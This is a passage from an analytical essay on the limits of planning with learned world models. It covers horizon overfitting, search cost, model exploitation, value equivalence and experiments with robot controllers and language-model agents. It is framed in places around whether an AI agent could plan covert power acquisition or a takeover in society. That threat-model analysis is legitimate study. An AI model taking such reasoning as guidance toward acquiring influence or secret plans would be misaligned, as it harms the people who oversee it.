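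Nobody knows ε for a town council, because it has to hold for every state and action, including actions no one has tried. The L1 distance also ignores how close a wrong prediction is. If the temperature will certainly be 20.0 degrees and the model predicts 20.1 with certainty, the distance is 2, the largest possible. The lemma is informative only if the planner groups situations into coarse states, such as "Hale votes yes". These states leave out details that may affect what happens next.

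### Why a shorter horizon can give a better plan

A planner with a poor model may do better by not planning as far ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains this as a form of overfitting, in which a system learns the noise in its data along with the patterns.

Suppose a planner has tried each of 20 actions five times, and each action really leads to a good state 20% of the time. The chance that a given action led to a good state in at least three of its five trials is about 6%, but the chance that this happened for at least one of the 20 actions is about 70%. The planner's model will therefore probably overestimate some action's chance of success by a factor of at least three. A planner that considers only the next reward ignores this error, but one with a long horizon may take a detour of several steps to reach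 the overestimated action, and it will plan to use that action repeatedly.

Jiang and colleagues make this precise by counting the policies the planner could choose when the rewards are fixed and the transition probabilities vary. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be best, so errors about transitions can't mislead the planner. Lengthening the horizon by raising γ never reduces the number of possible choices, and for γ close to 1 it is at least A<sup>S−2</sup>, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With 2 actions and 10 states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

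They then limit the loss from planning with discount factor γ when the true one is γ₀. With n observations of each action in each state, and N policies that could be best, the loss is with 95% confidence at most

(γ₀ − γ)R / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(40·S·A·N) / 2n)

The first term is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It rises with γ, both directly and through N, and shrinks as data accumulate. An intermediate horizon usually gives the smallest total, and the best horizon grows with the amount of data.

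To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions, and built models from between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. They scored every policy with the true discount factor of 0.99. Average loss was lowest when they planned with a discount factor well below 0.99, and the best planning discount factor rose as they used more records.

The formula is far too pessimistic. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) evaluated it for worlds of this kind in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A planner following it would ignore the future altogether with fewer than 50,000 samples and use the full horizon only with more than 900,000. Yet when the researchers repeated the experiment, intermediate horizons again did best with only 5 to 50 records. The trade-off is real, but the formula can't be used to find the best horizon.

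More recent planners show the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) reports a test on four simulated control tasks that varied only the planning horizon and kept the learned model fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, the planner scored 8.8% to 85.8% below its usual setting on three of the four, while planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The planner received a real observation at every step, but this feedback didn't remove the penalty for looking too far ahead.

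The planning horizon can also vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao et al., 2019) sets it according to how much error the model accumulates around each state. A campaigner could similarly plan the printing of leaflets months ahead but negotiations with councillors only a week ahead.

For social plans, these results give some support to Barak and Edelman's view that looking further ahead brings diminishing returns. Observations of any particular government are scarce, and much of what matters is hidden. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) finds that hidden information strengthens the case for a short horizon. But Jiang and colleagues judged every policy by its long-run reward, and the planners with short horizons earned more. An agent with a distant goal and a poor model of society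 might do best by repeatedly taking the next promising step, such as acquiring money or influence. A poor model limits how far ahead it is worth planning, but this does not imply that it limits what an agent can eventually achieve.

### The cost of searching with a perfect model

Search can fail even if the model makes no errors. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chain of states that has a reward only at the far end. In each state, one action moves the agent a step along the chain. Every other action sends it to a trap it never escapes.

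With A actions and a search horizon of n steps, there are A<sup>n</sup> possible sequences, and exactly one avoids the trap. A planner that tries m random sequences in its perfect model misses the good one every time with probability (1 − 1/A<sup>n</sup>)<sup>m</sup>. Its chance of finding it is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/A<sup>n</sup>)<sup>m</sup>

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, the chance is about 0.63 for a horizon of 3 steps and about 10<sup>−7</sup> for 10 steps. The planner would need about 7 billion samples for an even chance at 10 steps, and ten times as many for each further step.

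This is much steeper than the growth of model error in the simulation lemma. To keep the error below a fixed share of the total value, a planner that looks ten times further ahead needs a model roughly ten times more accurate per step. That may take a hundred times the data, since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, but this is still far less than a tenfold increase in samples for every step. Based on these two formulas alone, search would usually become the bottleneck first.

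The chain is an extreme case, though, because only one sequence succeeds and the planner searches blindly. Real goals can often be reached by many sequences. If 5 of the 10 actions were safe at each step, about one random sequence in 1,000 would succeed at a horizon of 10, and a planner that sampled 1,000 sequences would find at least one that works with probability 0.62.

Chang and colleagues also point out that the planner could avoid the failure by using a good value function to choose each action. Every state on the chain has some value, since the reward is still reachable, and the trap has none. A planner that compares the ten actions at each step and takes the one leading to the most valuable state needs only 100 comparisons to go ten steps. The value function has to guide each step, because if the planner uses it only to score the ends of random sequences, it will nearly always be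 comparing sequences that end in the trap and have no value.

With a value function this good, knowledge of the world substitutes for search. If the world is small enough, the planner can compute this function from a perfect model by working backwards from the reward. Otherwise it has to learn the function from experience, which can introduce errors.

Poor search and a poor model can also have the same symptoms. Jiang and colleagues gave a planner an accurate simulator of RockSample, a standard test problem, but limited how many possible futures it could sample before each move. The planner did best with an intermediate horizon, which lengthened as the limit rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000 samples. Someone who saw only that the planner did worse with a longer horizon could have wrongly blamed the model.

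### How comparing more plans inflates the winner's score

In the chain example, more search can only help because the model is perfect. With an imperfect model, a planner that compares many plans tends to pick one whose score is too high. This is the selection effect behind model exploitation. The same effect occurs at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

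Suppose the true values of plans average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The model scores each plan with an independent random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. Both the true values and the errors follow a bell curve. The model's scores are right on average, but the plan with the highest score tends to be worth less than its score. The last column of the table also assumes that one plan in a hundred exploits a flaw in the model, so that it scores 150 points but is worth zero.

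| Plans compared | Winner's predicted value | Winner's true value | Winner's true value if 1% of plans exploit a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 67 | 53 | 48 |
| 100 | 78 | 56 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 57 | 0 |

With only the ordinary errors, a longer search still finds better plans, but four-fifths of the predicted improvement does not occur. When a planner compares 1,000 plans, the one it chooses is predicted to earn 86 points but earns 57. Search can still be worthwhile despite this shortfall.

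The last column is more dangerous. A planner that considers ten plans will probably miss the flaw, while one that considers a thousand will almost certainly find and choose it. The extra search then makes the outcome worse even as the predicted score rises. So whether more search helps or harms depends on the model's rarest and largest errors, which its average accuracy hardly reflects.

Arumugam and colleagues prove a general version. When a planner chooses from a limited set of policies, its loss is at most the gap between the best policy in the set and the best policy of all, plus twice the model's largest error about any policy in the set. Adding policies never widens the gap, but it never reduces the largest error either. They suggest making policies harder to tailor to the model's mistakes, for example by having the planner assume that it will sometimes act at random. It then prefers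 plans that still work after a few wrong moves. In their random worlds, actual performance was best with a moderate amount of assumed randomness, and the best amount fell as the model improved.

The numerical example assumes that errors are independent between plans, which overstates the effect in some settings. If a planner is too optimistic about the economy and every plan depends on it equally, all the scores rise by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. Only errors that favour one plan over another can change the ranking. These errors are probably largest for unusual plans, because the planner has the least evidence about them. A plan to take power from humanity would be very unusual, so a high score for it in a learned model deserves particular suspicion, including from the agent itself.

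Errors in a value function inflate scores in the same way. Chang and colleagues find experimentally that, in the planners they study, this inflation matters more than the accuracy of the model.

### Models that are right only where it matters

A planner doesn't need a complete model of the world, as the leaf-blower campaign illustrated. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the same point, and *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) states it precisely.

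Value equivalence depends on the set of policies and the set of value functions that the planner will use. A model is *value equivalent* to the real world for these sets if, for every policy and value function in them, it gives the correct sum of the expected immediate reward and the discounted average value of the next state. The model may be wrong about anything that doesn't change this sum.

Whether a model's errors matter depends on the planner's goal. Suppose a driver can choose between a motorway, which takes 20 minutes half the time and 60 minutes otherwise, and a back road, which always takes 45. A crude model in which the motorway always takes 40 minutes is wrong about every motorway trip, but she can safely use it to minimise her average journey time, because the true average is also 40. If she has to catch a ferry that leaves in 50 minutes, she would still choose the motorway under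 this model and have an even chance of missing the ferry, although the back road would certainly get her there in time.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of adequate models shrinks as a planner adds policies and value functions, until only the perfect model remains. They also prove an upper limit on how many of a model's probabilities remain free to vary. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, a full model has 180 independent probabilities. Two sufficiently different policies and five independent value functions leave at most 100 of them free. With the same two policies, ten independent value functions leave none.

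They also show that training a model to predict states as accurately as possible can fail to find an adequate model even when one is available. A model too small to capture everything may use its capacity on details that don't affect the choice. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) criticizes classical model-learning methods for the same reason.

A model can be useful for planning even when the states it predicts are impossible. In a simple video game from Talvitie (2018), *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, a ship fires at three targets and earns 20 points for a bullseye. The model predicts each pixel from a small patch around it. The patch is too small to include a bullet just below a target, so the model produces a garbled explosion that never occurs in the game. If the reward function assigns that garbled image 20 points, the planner aims correctly. But a reward function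 that is perfect for real images may assign the garbled one any value, and planning can then fail badly. Talvitie concludes that error bounds based on predicting the correct states are too conservative and proves a tighter one based on predicting the correct rewards.

These results weaken the argument that nobody can plan in a society because it is too complicated to model. But value equivalence assumes that the probabilities are fixed, that the state contains everything relevant to what comes next, and that someone has specified in advance which policies and value functions matter. In politics, it is often hard to know beforehand which details are irrelevant. The equivalence also covers only the specified policies and those that can be built by mixing them state by state. A model that is exactly right about these may be very wrong about other policies, which a wide search will consider.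 A planner can therefore ignore the most detail when it has a narrow goal and a few familiar options. A long plan against opponents who may respond in many ways needs much more of the full model.

### What broad competence requires

Some agents learn directly which action to take, without a separate world model, and their developers may hope to avoid the difficulty of modelling the world. *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that under certain conditions developers cannot avoid it, because anyone who can question a sufficiently competent agent can reconstruct the world's transition probabilities from its choices alone.

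The proof recovers an agent's world model from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability each time a robot pushes it. The robot receives a goal that it can meet in either of two ways over 100 pushes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The robot's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing. If the door opens 30% of the time, a competent robot will pursue "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching near k = 30. Dividing the switching point by 100 therefore gives an estimate of the probability. Repeating this for each state, action and result yields the whole model.

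The theorem covers goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and alternatives between such sequences. Suppose the agent achieves every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then the reconstructed estimate of a transition with true probability p is wrong by at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the model's error is about 0.25 for goals with 10 sub-goals, 0.07 for 100 and 0.02 for 1,000. An agent that reliably achieves goals with more sub-goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action need not contain any recoverable model.

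The guarantee is weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error at 1,000 sub-goals is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability. The agent's model could therefore give the event a probability of zero and still meet the guarantee. This is a serious weakness when planning something secret that a single unlikely discovery would ruin.

The theorem's conditions are strict. The world must have finitely many states and transition probabilities that never change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the state completely, never act at random, and be competent at every goal in the class, although the proof uses only a small selection of those goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply. The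 researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to worlds the agent can't fully observe, provided the agent succeeds more than half as often as the best possible one. But the goals still refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has, and they have no deadline. In the proof, the best policy moves almost entirely at random until it happens to reach the right state, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

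Most of the remaining assumptions don't hold in societies. A country can't return to the state it was in before a coup, people change how they respond once they have seen a tactic, and campaigns have deadlines. Richens and colleagues expect the constraints on agents to be even stronger in more realistic worlds, but this is a conjecture. They argue that an agent can't become broadly competent without learning an accurate model of the world, and that where it can't learn such a model, it will have to learn as it acts, only as fast as the world responds.

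The theorem has limited implications for catastrophic plans because it concerns agents that succeed at a wide range of goals. An agent with one plan needs to be right only about what affects that plan, as in Grimm and colleagues' analysis. The theorem also shows that the model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It is more useful for interpreting success. If an AI system reliably achieved many different long-term goals involving people and institutions, that would be good evidence that it had an accurate model of them, even if its developers had never built one.

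## Controlled experiments that separate the model from the search

Proofs show how a poor world model or an inadequate search can ruin a plan, but not which of the two usually does. Experimenters investigate this by changing one component of a planner and keeping the rest fixed. This is easiest in simulation, where a program computes the exact consequences of every action and every trial can start from the same state, so most of the evidence comes from simulated robots and simple games.

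### One search procedure in two robot controllers

Chang and colleagues, whose chain of states showed how search can fail with a perfect model, also tested two existing controllers for simulated robots. They presented the results in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Each controller learns a value function and a model of how the robot moves. TD-MPC2 plans with its model. At every time step, it generates many short sequences of actions, predicts three steps of each and adds the value function's estimate for the final state. It refines the best sequences over several rounds, carries out the first action of the best one and plans again. MR.Q doesn't plan. Its *policy network*, which maps each state directly to an action, controls the robot. MR.Q learns to predict the next state only because this gives it a more useful internal description of the robot's situation.

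The controllers have similar designs, so the researchers could add TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and remove it from TD-MPC2. They tested both changes on 17 tasks in which simulated bodies have to balance, walk, hop or run. Twelve tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite and five from Gym. Search raised TD-MPC2's score on 12 of the 17 tasks and lowered MR.Q's on 16.

MR.Q's model was, if anything, more accurate than TD-MPC2's, so model error doesn't seem to explain MR.Q's trouble. Its error over the three steps of the search was lower on about three-quarters of the tasks. The predicted values that the search uses to rank plans were also closer to the truth on 11 of the 17 tasks. The table gives the error in those values and the effect of search for six of the Control Suite tasks, where scores run up to 1,000.

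| Task | TD-MPC2: error in predicted value | TD-MPC2: change in score with search | MR.Q: error in predicted value | MR.Q: change in score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, standing | 41 | +234 | 4 | −757 |
| Humanoid, walking | 41 | +273 | 15 | −291 |
| Two-legged walker, running | 12 | +158 | 13 | −263 |
| Cheetah, running | 3 | +40 | 2 | −174 |
| Dog, running | 5 | +23 | 1 | −208 |
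| Dog, standing | 4 | −349 | 16 | −238 |

The contrast between TD-MPC2 and MR.Q is less clear on the Gym tasks, where search harmed TD-MPC2 on four of the five. TD-MPC2 is therefore not generally immune to harm from search.

Chang and colleagues blame the value function. When a controller uses search, the search chooses the actions that the robot takes and records, but the value function is still trained to estimate what would follow if the policy network chose the next action. Its training therefore relies on estimates for actions the robot may never have tried, and choosing the highest values favours overestimates, as in model exploitation. Training the value function on the search's choices would avoid the mismatch but require a separate search for each of the 256 examples in every training batch.

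Their measurements fit this account. Adding search to MR.Q produced inflated values on nearly every task they checked, and the one task where search helped, Ant, a four-legged walker, had the least inflation. TD-MPC2's values were less inflated overall, but they were too high on the five tasks where search harmed it.

A correlation across a handful of tasks could have other causes, so the attempted repair is better evidence. The researchers built a new controller, MRS.Q, by adding the same three-step search to MR.Q and increasing its value functions from two to ten. MRS.Q uses the lowest of the ten estimates, so a state scores highly only if all ten estimates are high. They tested it on more than 50 tasks, including HumanoidBench, a set of harder tasks for a humanoid robot with or without dexterous hands. The table shows average scores, where higher is better and each collection of tasks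 has its own scale.

| Controller | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench without hands | HumanoidBench with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q without search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

MRS.Q had the highest average of the eight controllers on every collection except the Control Suite. Taking the lowest of ten estimates also raised TD-MPC2's average on all four collections, though only slightly on most.

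The repair works well on the humanoid with hands but less well elsewhere. On Gym, MRS.Q's advantage over MR.Q without search is within the margin of error. On the Control Suite, MRS.Q scores slightly lower than MR.Q without search and uses far more computation. The explanation is also weaker there. Cutting the ten value functions back to two lowered MRS.Q's score by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, but by only 0.04 on the Control Suite, where the gap between MRS.Q and MR.Q with search is 0.16. MRS.Q also includes a few smaller changes, such as removing random noise from the robot's actions, and undoing any one of those tested lowered its Control Suite score by at most 0.04. The changes may be able to substitute for one another, or something else may have caused part of the damage.

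The experiment shows that a model's accuracy doesn't by itself determine whether search will help. Accuracy may still matter, because the experiment didn't test planning with a bad model. Both models were good over three steps, and the controllers look only three steps ahead partly to stop errors from building up.

It is also debatable whether the fault lies with "search", because the result moves much of the blame from one learned predictor, the model of the robot's movements, to another, the value function. That hardly refutes someone who doubts that a machine could foresee the effects of a political campaign. These robots also plan over a tiny fraction of their task, observe the result of every action immediately, and can fall over any number of times.

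### A method that fails with perfect dynamics

The most direct way to test whether model error caused a failure is to remove the error. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* for methods that train an agent on a fixed set of records, such as logs of a robot's past movements, without letting it act in the real environment. These methods train a world model on the records, and the agent then practises in the model. Each practice run starts from a recorded state and lasts only a few steps, because longer runs would accumulate errors. The methods also subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain.

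When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the exact simulator and changed nothing else, the methods failed completely on most of the environments they tested. They also blended the learned model's predictions with the exact ones in varying proportions for one method, MOPO, which failed as the blend became more accurate. These results contradict developers' assumption that any remaining failures came from errors in the model.

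The failure comes from stopping the practice runs early. Some states can be reached only on the last step of a run, whatever the agent does. Training uses the estimated value of such a state to judge the action that led to it, but the agent never acts from that state, so nothing corrects the estimate. The agent comes to favour actions that lead to states whose values are overestimated, the error spreads to the states before them, and the estimates grow without limit.

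Sims and colleagues checked whether the agent was instead exploiting false rewards in the learned model. Rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the value estimates, but the model's rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones. In a small test world with exact dynamics, correcting the value estimates only at the states on the edge made training succeed.

This also explains why the methods had worked with flawed models. The penalty for uncertainty happened to hold down the inflated values. An exact simulator has no uncertainty, so the penalty fell to zero and the values exploded. The method the paper proposes, which lowers uncertain value estimates directly, works with both learned and exact dynamics.

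The study shows that an agent's parts can become adapted to one another's flaws, so that improving one part alone makes the whole worse. An experimenter who swaps in a better model, sees no improvement and concludes that fidelity doesn't matter may be overlooking this effect. The finding is limited, however. With an exact model, a developer would have no reason to stop practice runs early, and letting them continue to the end would make the problem disappear. The agents also learned a policy in advance and didn't search for a plan when they had to act.

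### Evidence that fidelity limits planners

The earlier finding from *HaM-World* that a planner usually does worse when it looks 20 steps ahead seems to suggest the opposite. The usual horizon was 6 steps. The table shows the results for its four simulated control tasks and how the model's prediction error grows as it predicts further ahead.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Return at 20 steps | Prediction error 5 steps ahead | Prediction error 20 steps ahead |
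|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger spinning an object | 254 | 36 | 1.4 | 11.6 |
| Arm reaching a target | 151 | 126 | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| Cheetah running | 184 | 168 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 59 | 62 | 1.3 | 7.3 |

Errors 20 steps ahead were five to eight times as large as errors 5 steps ahead, which suggests that compounding error ruined the longer plans.

But a longer horizon also makes the search harder, and the planner generated 128 candidate sequences in each of six rounds, whatever their length. The planner may have done worse because its model was wrong about the twentieth step, because its candidates covered a much smaller share of the possible sequences, or both. Rerunning the 20-step test with the exact simulator would isolate the effect of model error, and rerunning it with many more candidates would isolate the effect of sparse search. The sizes of the losses don't show which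 explanation is right. The reaching arm had the largest error at 20 steps but lost 16% of its return, while the finger lost 86%. Comparisons between tasks are rough, though, because the errors are in each model's internal units.

A second experiment in the paper avoids this confusion. The researchers put HaM-World's model and TD-MPC2's model in the same 600 situations and had each rank the same 64 candidate sequences, so any difference had to come from how well each model predicted and valued the results. HaM-World's model picked the truly best candidate 33% of the time and TD-MPC2's 15%, compared with under 2% for a random guess. When the researchers carried out the first action of each chosen sequence, the average return was 123 with HaM-World's model and 97 with TD-MPC2's.

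This is the cleanest evidence among these experiments that a better model leads to better decisions when the search is held fixed. However, each system used its own reward and value estimates, so "model" here means everything that goes into the score. The team that built the winning system also ran the test. HaM-World took about 25 milliseconds per decision, compared with 8 for TD-MPC2. In the same time, a planner with TD-MPC2's model could consider roughly three times as many candidates, which might recover some of the difference.

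Other tests in the paper made the model worse but kept the same planning method. Removing the model's memory of earlier steps and retraining it raised its six-step prediction error on the pole-balancing task from 0.009 to 0.110 and lowered the return on the finger task from 254 to 34. The researchers also changed the environment without retraining the system. Making the spinning object 50% heavier lowered the return on the finger task to 211, and delaying every action by two steps lowered it to 74. A delay would make the task harder even for a planner with a perfect model, so only part of that loss comes from wrong predictions.

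### Prediction error as a guide to planning

Even if fidelity matters, choosing the world model with the lowest prediction error can select a poor planner. Singh, an independent researcher, found such a case while trying to reproduce published results for LeWorldModel, a small world model that learns from images (*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, 2026). The task was TwoRoom, in which a dot has to reach a goal in one of two rooms joined by a door.

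Singh compared three trained versions: his early attempt, which had mistakes in how it handled the data; the original developers' release; and his corrected version. One-step error is measured relative to a baseline that assumes nothing moves, so a score of 1 means the model is no better than that baseline. The other columns show how often the planner reached a position 25 or 100 frames later in a recorded episode.

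| Version | One-step error | Goal 25 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Developers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Models with lower error were more successful at reaching near goals, but the least accurate of the three did much better than the others on far goals. The two more accurate models tended to overshoot. With 50 steps allowed, they finished 117 and 123 units from the goal on average, farther away than random actions did, while the least accurate model finished 41 units away. Extra time helped the least accurate model a great deal and the others hardly at all.

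The planner's design probably matters here. It looked 25 steps ahead and carried out all 25 before planning again, so with 50 steps allowed, it made only two plans and could correct itself only once. A goal 100 frames away was usually beyond its horizon, so it had to judge plans that stopped partway. It scored them by how close the final state seemed to the goal in the model's internal description. Even when a model predicts the next step accurately, that score can be a poor measure of a plan's quality. Singh suggests that an accurate model may make the planner favour extreme actions, which carry the dot too far, but he didn't test this.

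These numbers support only tentative conclusions. Singh ran only 50 episodes per cell and trained each version once. The two accurate versions also used three frames of history while the early version used one, which could explain the difference as well as accuracy does. The reversal is probably not due to chance variation between episodes, but it could plausibly be due to variation between training runs. Another result in the same paper shows that even a highly significant difference can disappear when a different version is tested. In a carefully matched test whose design Singh had fixed in advance, the planner's success rate was 39 percentage points higher for goals in its own room than for goals through the door, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in ten million times. When he repeated the test with his corrected version, the difference was −6 points and no longer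 statistically significant.

Even so, a single counterexample shows that the rule isn't safe, and there are general reasons to expect more. Value equivalence implies that many of a model's errors don't affect the choice of plan, and that accuracy about many things doesn't improve it. The measured error also depends on which actions the developer tests. Singh's corrected model had an error of 0.068 on action sequences like those in its training data, but 0.116 on the simpler sequences that the planner could produce.

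### Language models with a simulator to consult

Robot controllers search by a fixed procedure, but a language-model agent with a simulator has to decide when to use it, what to try and how to interpret the result. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can read images, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The agents had to cross a grid without falling in, find their way through realistic rooms, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

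At each turn, the agent could either take an action or try it out in a copy of the environment. The copy gave exact results, so the world model had perfect fidelity. Most of the models still did worse on average when they had access to it, with the exception of the GPT-5 family. Across all the tests in the paper, some agents used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, agents misused the predictions about 15% of the time, and performance fell by up to 5% in some comparisons. Forcing agents to simulate before acting didn't reliably help either.

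The agents had room to improve. Without the simulator, GPT-5 reached the target on the grid 77% of the time, but it completed only 19% of the robot-arm tasks and 6% of the Sokoban puzzles. Looking ahead should help in Sokoban, because a box pushed into a corner can't be pulled out.

The simulator predicts the result of one action, and the agent has to do the rest of the search. Qian and colleagues found that agents often tried only one possible future, failed to compare alternatives, or let their own reasoning override the simulator's predictions. Sokoban has only 1,024 sequences of five moves, and a simple program could try them all. These agents had a perfect model but barely used it to search, so fidelity was not their bottleneck.

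The agents also answered questions about pictures, and could use a video generator to show what a scene would look like after some change. Every model family except Llama used it in fewer than a tenth of cases, and scores barely changed. The Llama models used it most but improved little. Within the GPT family, smaller models used it more often than larger ones. These results don't show a permanent inability, because the nine models are no longer the newest and a developer could train an agent specifically to use a simulator.

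In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that fidelity matters when the agent is shown a prediction. They gave the same agent no prediction of what its action would do, an unreliable prediction or a perfect one. Unreliable predictions made its choices worse than having none, and perfect predictions made them better. They counted a choice as correct only if it exactly matched a reference agent's action, so equally good alternatives counted as wrong, and the test doesn't directly measure whether the agent completes tasks.

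The WorldEvolver system tries to improve its predictions during use without any retraining. It stores the outcome of each action and later retrieves similar cases. When a prediction turns out wrong, a language model writes a general rule to prevent the mistake from recurring. At each step, the agent drafts an action, receives the predicted result unless the system has low confidence in it, and then makes its final choice.

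Zhang and colleagues tested WorldEvolver on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld and 90 science tasks in ScienceWorld, both text-based environments. They report that it predicted more accurately than rival methods with each of three underlying language models, and that it led to more completed tasks than the other world-model methods they compared. WorldEvolver both improves the predictions and hides the doubtful ones, so the gain in completed tasks can't be credited to fidelity alone. The agent also searches very little. It considers one draft and may replace it, so a good prediction helps mainly by warning the agent against a bad draft.

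The two studies are compatible if a perfect prediction helps only an agent that reads it and acts on it. WorldEvolver decides when to predict and when the result is reliable enough to show, and Qian and colleagues' agents often handled these decisions badly. But the studies differ in their tasks, models and measures of success, any of which might explain the different results.

### Varying the model and the search together

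Changing one component at a time can miss the answer even when the experiment is well run. Suppose that a planner compares either 100 or 10,000 plans, using either a learned model or an exact one, and succeeds at these invented rates:

| | 100 plans compared | 10,000 plans compared |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 30% | 33% |
| Exact model | 35% | 80% |

In this example, improving only the model's fidelity gains 5 points and improving only the search gains 3, so someone who tried just one would conclude that it wasn't the bottleneck. Improving both gains 50 points, because the planner needs a model good enough to recognise a good plan and a search wide enough to find one.

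A *factorial* experiment, which tests every combination of several levels of each component, would reveal this. The blending technique that Sims and colleagues used could set the model's accuracy anywhere between that of the learned version and that of the exact one. Search effort is easier to vary, since the experimenter only has to change the number of candidate plans. The horizon should stay the same throughout, because changing it would change both components at once, as happened in the 20-step test.

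The model's training also has to be finished before the comparison begins. The search determines what the robot does, and therefore what data the model learns from, so changing the search during training changes the model too. When *HaM-World* retrained its system from scratch with a different search method, return fell by about 10% on the cheetah task and 9% on the finger task. Average prediction error on the reaching task rose by a third, although this varied a lot between training runs.

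Chang and colleagues' results suggest that the value function can determine whether search helps or harms, so it should be a third component in the experiment, with an exact version where the world is small enough to compute one. The experimenter should also record each chosen plan's predicted score and actual result to detect model exploitation.

None of the experiments described here tests every combination of model fidelity and search. The one that ranks the same 64 candidates with two models compares two levels of fidelity at one level of search. Chang and colleagues turned search on and off in two controllers whose models happened to be about equally accurate. They also cite 2023 work by Palenicek and colleagues as showing that even perfect models bring diminishing gains, which is a finding about model fidelity.

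The full experiment is feasible for robots and games because the simulator is the exact model. No exact model of a town council exists, so half of the table above would stay empty. The nearest substitute would be to give some campaigners better information about the councillors, others more time to compare plans, and others both, and then count the votes. This would require many councils, and the campaigners would vary more in ability than robots do.

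## Physical systems: learned simulators and the limits set by chaos

Physicists have good equations for a bouncing ball or a moving mass of air, but nobody has an exact model of a town council. A planner in the physical world can therefore start with a much better world model than a political campaigner can. The model's predictions may still fail, because in a chaotic system a tiny error in the starting state soon becomes a large one, even when the model is exact.

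### How many bounces anyone can predict

Suppose the error in a prediction starts at δ and grows exponentially at a rate λ, so that after time t it has reached δe<sup>λt</sup>. If the planner can tolerate an error of Δ, the prediction stays useful until δe<sup>λt</sup> = Δ. Solving for t gives the prediction time:

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Prediction time grows only logarithmically with measurement precision, so measuring ten times more precisely adds about 2.3/λ to the prediction time, however good the measurements already were.

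Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, calculates how fast errors grow on a simplified pinball table. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, separated by gaps of L = 5 cm, and a ball bounces among them without friction. Two balls launched on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart hit the first disk at slightly different points, where the surface directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. A bounce doubles this angle, so the outgoing paths diverge by at least 2d/R. After crossing the gap to the next disk, the balls are at least (2L/R)d apart. With these sizes, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

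Nobody can place the ball more precisely than about the width of an atom, 10<sup>−10</sup> m. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing its position more precisely would make its speed less certain. Over twelve bounces, an atom-sized error grows by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, about 240 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so a ball aimed at the centre of the next disk might miss it.

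The formula gives the same answer. Here λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce, so a tenfold improvement in precision adds only about 1.4 predictable bounces. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows about three predictable bounces, and making it a million times more accurate, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine more.

The calculation is simple geometry, so more intelligence doesn't help with it. Heninger says a superintelligence might beat people at predicting the eighth bounce if it could build better cameras or smoother disks. By the formula, it would need to launch the ball with an accuracy of about 50 nanometres. The bottleneck in this game is knowledge of the starting state, which a planner has to get from instruments.

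### Why weather may have a fixed limit

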